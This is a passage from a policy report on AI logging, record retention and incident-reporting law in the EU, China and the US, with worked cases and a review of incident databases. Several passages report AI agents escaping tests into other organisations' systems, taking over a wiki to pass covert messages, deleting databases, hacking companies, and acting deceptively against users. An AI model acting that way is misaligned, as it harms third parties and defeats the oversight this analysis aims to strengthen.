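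Developers of open-weight models are exempt from most of these requirements if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this.

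Models with systemic risk also come under Article 55, and for these models the code comes closer to covering records of use. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, lists what developers should document after a serious incident, including the chain of events, the model involved, the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them. Developers have to keep this material for at least five years.

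The code's preamble says developers need to keep track of relevant information before they hear of an incident, because by then it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". But the code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary prompts and outputs, so a developer can still delete them after 30 days.

The code also allows for developers losing contact with users. Signatories have to describe how other companies have built the model into their products, but only as far as they know. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

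### Tracing suppliers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027, requires a kind of custody record for software and devices that can connect to other devices or to a network. Under Article 23, for ten years after each delivery, each company in the supply chain must be able to name whoever supplied it with a product and, where it has the information, the companies it supplied. An authority could use these names to trace a faulty product back to its maker, one company at a time.

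This rule wouldn't have led anyone to the thief who impersonated the letting agent, because it covers businesses that make or sell the product, not the people who use it. Only market surveillance authorities can ask for the names, so the tenant couldn't. The names also don't show which model answered a particular request. The act mostly leaves out services that people use only over the internet, unless they support a product it covers, so the aggregator and the cloud platform would probably have had no duty under it.

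The act also requires manufacturers to keep an inventory of a product's main software components. They don't have to publish it, but an authority can demand it when checking whether the product is secure. The act was written for ordinary software and leaves unclear whether a model counts as a component. If it does, the inventory for a product like Cursor's would have to include the base model.

Covered products must also record security-related activity, such as access to data or changes to it, where their maker's risk assessment calls for it. Users must be able to opt out, which protects them from being monitored through their own software but would also let a dishonest operator switch off the log.

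### Missing records in product liability cases

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), gives companies a financial reason to keep evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, so an injured person will rely on the national version.

Suppose a family uses an AI agent to organise its home computer, and the agent deletes fifteen years of photographs. If the family sues the vendor and shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include creating a new document, such as a readable summary of a long log.

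If the vendor has the log and refuses to disclose it, the court has to presume that the agent was defective. If the vendor deleted the log months ago under an ordinary retention policy, that presumption probably doesn't apply, because the vendor no longer has the log. The family can still rely on a rule for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving a defect, especially because the technology is complex. These claimants only have to show that a defect is likely, so the family doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor may rebut the resulting presumption, but it would have little evidence to use without the log.

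A further presumption applies to products that break mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage in question. According to the directive's preamble, this includes products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. That wording fits Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires systems to be built with the ability to log. It fits Article 19 less well, because a vendor that builds in proper logging but deletes the logs too early has broken a rule about its own conduct, and the product itself may still comply.

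The directive also encourages sellers to keep custody records. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor, which has one month to name such a company or its own supplier. A distributor that can't name either becomes liable for the damage. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, only an authority can request this information, not the victim.

These rules help only some victims. Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The shop that lost its customer database couldn't claim. Nor could most rejected job applicants, since lost salary is covered only if it results from one of those kinds of damage. The disclosure rules apply to the parties in the case, so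 whether a court can order a cloud platform that isn't a defendant to hand over its logs depends on national law.

A victim has three years to sue from when they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. The AI Act requires documents to be kept for ten years, which matches that limit, but it requires logs to be kept for only six months, so they may be deleted long before a victim sues.

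### China's labels and US laws on frontier models

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 1, 2025, require online services to keep logs when they supply such content without a visible label at a user's request. Services have to mark AI-generated content visibly where it might mislead people, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the service's name or code and a reference number. They may leave out the visible label if the user asks and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The logs must include information about who received the content, and services must keep them for at least six months.

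The log makes up for the evidence the label would have provided. If an unlabelled fake video causes harm, the police can look for the account that requested it. The required record identifies the recipient but needn't include the whole conversation, so it may reveal less than a full activity log. But the rule depends on people using the model through a service. Someone who runs downloaded Qwen weights at home can produce unlabelled content without having to request it from a service.

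China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whatever the level of risk. The EU's top court has repeatedly refused to allow general retention rules of this kind for phone records.

The main US laws on advanced AI cover developers' own documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. A company that redacts part of these documents, for example to protect trade secrets, must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to keep users' prompts or the model's answers.

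New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, and it doesn't require usage logs either. In early December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it but had passed none.

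Older areas of US law can be stricter about keeping records of AI use. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with job applications and selection criteria. This requirement doesn't depend on how powerful the model is. An employer that uses an AI hiring tool there may therefore have to keep the tool's results eight times as long as the EU's minimum.

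### One hiring tool sold in three ways

Suppose the hiring tool goes on the European market in 2028, after the new rules take effect. The vendor first builds it on the developer's API and runs the tool on its own servers. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control, and the vendor must also keep the documents about the tool. The developer has no duty to keep the prompts, because Article 19 covers the hiring tool's logs and the developer isn't the tool's provider.

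If a recruitment agency resells a high-risk hiring tool under its own brand, Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers the provider's duties from the original vendor to the agency. But the tool still runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor has the logs and no longer has a duty to keep them. The agency must keep only the logs under its control, and it may have none. The employer might have only a list of scores. A regulator might decide that an agency with a contractual right to the logs controls them, but the text is unclear on this.

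Article 25 offers two partial remedies. The vendor and the agency may agree by contract that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. Otherwise, the vendor must cooperate with the agency, including by handing over technical documents, explaining known failures and giving technical access. This cooperation would help the agency comply with the act, but the duty to cooperate does not explicitly require the vendor to preserve logs.

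In the third version, the vendor builds the tool on downloaded weights and installs it on the employer's machines. The employer controls the logs and must keep them. The vendor is still responsible for the tool's documentation, but if the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk, its developer may never have written the documents the vendor would like to consult. The vendor also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier, because Article 25 exempts suppliers of other open-source components but not of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with a vendor it has never heard of, unless the licence counts as one.

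| Record | Tool built on an API | Same tool under another brand | Same tool on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs held by the seller | Vendor, at least six months | Agency, at least six months, if it controls any | Vendor, only if logs reach it |
| Usage logs held by the employer | Employer, at least six months | Employer, at least six months | Employer, at least six months |
| Usage logs held only by the original vendor | – | Nobody, unless the contract provides otherwise or the agency counts as controlling them | – |
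| Prompts and outputs held by the developer | Nobody | Nobody | None exist |
| Documents about the tool | Vendor, ten years | Agency, ten years | Vendor, ten years |
| Documents about the model | Developer or its EU representative, ten years | Developer or its EU representative, ten years | Nobody, if the model is open-source without systemic risk |
| Names of suppliers | Probably nobody, if the tool is only an online service | Probably nobody, if the tool is only an online service | Each company in the supply chain, ten years |
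| The model itself | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

An employer can also become a provider without buying a hiring tool. If a manager pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, the employer has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The employer would have the full duties of a provider under Article 25, probably without realising it. The chatbot company wouldn't have to help the employer meet those duties if it had clearly ruled out such uses.

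### Cost and control

Companies object that such duties are expensive. Storing text costs little, but the cost of writing the documentation and protecting the logs is a more serious concern. A ten-person vendor has to produce much the same technical file as a large one, and its logs would hold the work histories of thousands of strangers. The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones, which should make the documentation less of a burden. Protecting the logs remains a problem, which is a reason to keep them for a limited time and restrict who can read them.

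Some companies also object to the scope of the rules. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Developers of open-weight models have an especially strong objection to any rule requiring them to log use. They can't observe how people use the weights they publish, so such a rule would in effect forbid them to publish weights.

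The law can require records from whoever holds the data. The AI Act already does this for high-risk systems by requiring companies to keep only the logs under their control. The European Union took a similar approach in the Omnibus when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The preamble suggests that a provider that keeps effective control of its system, for instance through a web interface, could monitor misuse. It also recognizes that what a provider can reasonably do after release depends partly on whether the release was open-source.

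This answers the developers' objection but creates problems for investigators. The company that holds the data may be the one under suspicion, and an operator who uses a model to commit crimes won't obey a duty to log them. Even when the companies are honest, one can have the duty to keep records while another has the data. When the hiring tool was rebranded, the duty passed to the agency but the data stayed with the vendor.

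The second difficulty is much easier to fix. Article 25 already requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and allows the Commission's AI Office to publish model terms for them. Those terms could make one company in each chain responsible for keeping the full log, and require the others to tell an investigator which company that is. The vendor in the rebranded case already has the log on its servers, so the main change would be that it could no longer delete the log the next day.

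## Incident reports when the developer cannot see the use

A legally required log is useful only if somebody knows to ask for it. Authorities often learn about a problem from an incident report. A developer that can't observe how people use its model has the least information to include in one, and may not know that an incident has happened.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Experts haven't agreed on what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the word for both events that caused harm and near misses. The OECD limits "incident" to events that led to harm, and calls an event a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to an incident. Here, an incident is an event that caused harm, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a hazard is a condition that makes harm more likely.

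The online shop had an incident when its agent deleted the customer database. If the server had refused the command, the event would have been a near miss. The administrator's password was a hazard as long as it was in the configuration file, whether or not any agent found it.

A report is also different from the evidence behind it. The shop might report that its agent deleted the database because an internal web page wrongly listed it as retired. Nobody could check that without the agent's log, the page and the server's records. The report is still useful because it can leave out customers' messages and prompt an investigator to ask for the logs before the shop deletes them. But its author chooses what to include and may be wrong. In September, Anthropic withdrew an explanation it had given in its July account of its own models' break-ins.

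### Who has to report, and how fast

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition excludes near misses because an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

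| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed the code | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A voluntary way to comply with Article 55 |
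| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Little practical effect yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

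The code's deadlines start on the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11, but OpenAI discovered its role only on July 20, so a five-day limit would have expired on July 25. If an unknown operator had run the same agents on downloaded weights, the developer's deadline might never have started.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the first report to cover seven points, but the root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

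The starting date for *Article 73* of the EU AI Act is August 2, 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed the main rules for those until December 2027 at the earliest, so few companies are likely to report under it before then. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025), but no final version seems to have appeared. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

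The US state laws have short deadlines but cover very few events. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a company often can't tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report was supposed to start that investigation. Even when a report is required, it needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

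### What companies have reported so far

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. A California emergency official told a state legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the attack arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it killed nobody and did no serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. MLex (2026) reports a dispute over whether the act's exemption for research and testing still applies once a model has escaped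 from its test and reached other people's systems.

In another case, it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said on September 7 that an incident report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI had reported neither the wiki case nor one in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems. The spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. Outsiders can't settle the question because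 the reports aren't public.

California's reports are confidential too. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary without company names. If the threshold doesn't change, the first summary may contain very little.

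Companies have been slow to report incidents even when they knew what had happened. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and announced a framework for faster reporting. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

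Governments are now asking developers to report more. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The United States has no general federal reporting law for AI. But in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

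### Monitoring from outside

In most of these cases the developer was running the agents itself. The Code of Practice also covers incidents the developer cannot see. Under Measure 9.1, a developer has to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, it must also tell users, companies that modify or build on the model, and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities.

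Outsiders sometimes discover how AI models are being used. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, brought both the wiki and the RubyGems activity to public attention. Google and Ukrainian specialists identified the Alibaba model that the LAMEHUG malware relied on, and Alibaba could have learned of this use from their reports.

A reporting channel is less dependable, because the person harmed has to know whose model was involved. The tenant who paid rent to a thief might complain to the bank, the police and perhaps the letting agent, but had no reason to think of an AI developer. Companies in the middle of the chain know more, but may prefer not to tell a supplier that their own product has failed. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya write that the lack of agreed responsibilities leads to "finger-pointing"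 between organisations.

The code allows for incomplete reports. Developers supply each item to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet have.

### A report on a modified open-weight model

Suppose a developer that has signed the code publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. Someone trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and posts the result under a new name. An unknown operator runs an agent on the modified model, and the agent breaks into a clinic's network and encrypts its appointment records. The clinic closes for two days, and a local newspaper covers the story.

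The original developer probably still has to report. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, people who modify a model generally take over as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

How much the developer can report depends on whether police find the operator's server. The table assumes that the server, if found, still has the model file and some prompts on its disk, and that the police share them.

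| What the report asks for | Server found | Only the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Yes | Approximately, from the clinic |
| Harm and victims | Yes, from the clinic | Yes, from the clinic |
| Chain of events | Mostly | Only inside the clinic's network |
| Model involved | Yes, by comparing the weights | Unknown |
| Material showing the model's role | The model file and prompts | None |
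| The developer's response | A public warning and requests to remove the modified copy | None |
| Advice to the authorities | Names of platforms that host the copy | None |
| Root cause, with inputs and outputs | Partly, by rerunning the prompts | No |
| Related patterns or near misses | Only from outside sources | No |

With access to the server, the developer could produce a respectable report without having logged anything. The report would lack the prompts the operator had deleted and any sign of the same misuse elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model could look for such signs in its traffic.

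Without the server, there would be no report to fill the second column. The newspaper story wouldn't mention a model, so a developer who read it would have no reason to connect itself with the attack. The clinic might have to report the breach under data protection or cybersecurity law, but official figures would record it as ordinary ransomware. A developer can learn from the code's outside monitoring about harms that somebody has already traced to its model, but can't use that monitoring to trace them.

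### Incident databases

Several organisations collect incidents without waiting for companies to report them. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI helped to found, accepts submissions from anyone, mostly links to news stories. Editors group the stories about one event into a single incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

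The OECD's monitor instead uses software to collect news articles from around the world, and AI models classify each event as an incident or a hazard and write the summary. The AI Index put the monitor's count for January 2026 at 435, more than the other database recorded in all of 2025. A gap that large must mostly reflect the different methods, so neither figure can be taken as the number of AI incidents worldwide.

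The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* shows that such entries are useful for finding an event but are poor evidence about it. The entry accurately summarises the break-ins by Anthropic's models. However, the software classed the event as an incident because it had caused "harm to property", a judgement lawyers would dispute. It also recorded the AI's task as detecting anomalies, although the models had been attacking computer systems.

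Both collections depend on journalists, who write about deaths, famous companies and strange behaviour. An agent that quietly corrupts an accounting firm's files is unlikely to make the news, and if it did, the story might not name the model. The number of recorded incidents can also rise because AI has become more newsworthy. A company could therefore learn almost nothing from the totals about whether its own model was getting safer.

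### Transcripts that users share

For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 incidents in which a system had acted against its user's intentions or done something covert or deceptive. Most caused little damage, so databases built from news reports would have missed nearly all of them.

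The transcripts came from users, so the method needs no access to a developer's logs and works for any model, including one that someone runs at home. The users also chose to publish them, which avoids much of the privacy problem with stored chats. A transcript can still reveal private details about other people, though.

The 698 cases are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but that isn't the rate at which AI systems misbehave. People post conversations because they are funny, alarming or impressive, and hardly anyone posts an agent's routine success. People who use coding agents and talk about them on X are probably overrepresented, while a bank's employees would be dismissed for posting their conversations. Successful deception biases the figure downward, because the deceived users don't know there is anything to post.

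The trend is more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while general posts about the subject rose by a factor of only 1.7. If growing interest alone had caused the increase, the two should have risen by similar amounts. Growing interest therefore leaves a factor of about 2.9 unexplained. But people were also giving agents more work and more access to their computers during those months, which would produce more incidents even if the rate of misbehaviour per task stayed the same.

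A shared transcript is weak evidence about a single case. A screenshot may leave out the user's instruction to misbehave, and it rarely shows the system prompt, the tool outputs or the exact model version. Someone can also forge a transcript. An investigator would treat it as a tip and ask the user for the original session file, or the provider for its log, before either disappears.

### Linking incidents to use

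An incident count means little unless the regulator also knows how much people use the product. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports about a legal research tool that handled two million requests, and 10 about another that handled 100,000. The second tool has fewer reports but a higher rate, 100 per million requests compared with 20, so the regulator should inspect it first.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect the missing figures and link three kinds of information: which products contain a model and who uses them, how people use each product, and what harm or benefit follows. Model hosts could supply total use by sector and region, and app makers could supply the purposes of requests. Payment companies already send aggregated data of this kind to Britain's statistics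 office. The linked figures could show, for example, that many employers screen applicants with the same model, so one biased model could affect applicants across an industry.

Usage figures are totals rather than transcripts, so they pose much less risk to users. The main objection is that figures on who uses what would help competitors. They are also hard to collect for open-weight models. Stein and colleagues note that cloud companies could still report on the models they host, but that deployments on people's own hardware would be too small and scattered to survey at scale.

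Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed what companies were doing and found little evidence that anyone tracked how open models were used and shared that information. They found not much more for closed models, apart from early examples such as Anthropic's summaries from Clio. Developers monitored for policy violations but rarely published summaries of what they found. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that app makers may be best placed to collect usage information, and developers to combine and publish it. That division seems sensible, provided app makers' contracts with their customers allow them to share the information.

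### Tumbler Ridge

Even when a developer has a user's account and conversations, and its staff have read them, it might tell nobody. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Wall Street Journal, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police.

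OpenAI's managers decided not to refer the user to the police. The company's rule at the time was to do so only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the managers judged that the conversations didn't show one. OpenAI closed the account but did not pass on the user's name, the conversations or the fact that it had banned anyone.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people, two at the family home and six at the town's secondary school, and then died by suicide. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and gave them information about the account. About ten days later, the public learned of the earlier warning from the newspaper. OpenAI then disclosed that the user had opened a second account after the ban. It had found that account only after the police released the attacker's name.

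Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In a letter to him in late February, the company said it had loosened its criteria so that it could refer users to the police even if they hadn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. It wrote that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also said it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and improve its detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, and families of the victims have sued.

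No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew of the attacker and had visited the home in earlier years over mental health concerns. Better logging would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI already had the relevant record. The reporting laws described above would not have required OpenAI to act either, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody had been hurt in June, and the AI Act and the state laws mostly concern harm that has already happened or a model that has misbehaved.

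### How wide a reporting duty should be

A duty to report every threatening conversation could produce far more mistaken referrals than justified ones, however attractive it looks after a case like this. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's billion users are planning serious violence, and that its checks catch 80% of them and wrongly flag one in 20,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 800 justified referrals and 50,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than 2% would concern a real plan. The people wrongly reported would include novelists, frightened victims and teenagers in distress, and armed officers would go to some of their homes. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its original caution.

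Human review improves these odds, since reviewers can discard obvious fiction. But they would have to read tens of thousands of private conversations, which poses the same risks to privacy and candour as storing chats. A wide duty would also push dangerous users towards downloaded models, where nobody could flag them. A narrower rule makes more sense. Trained reviewers would refer a person when the conversations suggest a serious risk, even without a date or a target, and the company would record its reasons when it decides not to refer someone. An inquiry could later examine those reasons.

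The case for a wide reporting duty is much stronger when the reports are about a model's own behaviour, such as an agent breaking out of a test or deleting the wrong database. A regulator can learn from these events without the user's name, and a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't send police to anyone's home. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases, and trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

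A regulator could receive more reports of near misses than it can read. If a company handles a million agent runs a day and one in 10,000 ends in a near miss, it would have 100 to report every day. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. A regulator would probably learn more from a monthly table of near misses by type, with a few described in full, than from 3,000 separate forms.

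A reporting duty that begins when a developer becomes aware of an incident also rewards developers who don't look. A developer that sells only through intermediaries, keeps no content and reads no complaints would have almost nothing to report. The code's requirement to monitor outside sources partly corrects this. Lawmakers could go further and place the first duty to report on whichever company hosts the model or runs the product, and require it to send the developer a copy.

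Regulators can also use laws unrelated to incident reporting. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for records of safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't have to show that an event met SB 53's threshold. It can compel a company to hand over an internal account of an incident the company never reported. But it has to know which company to ask, and a developer that never learned of the incident will have no account of it.
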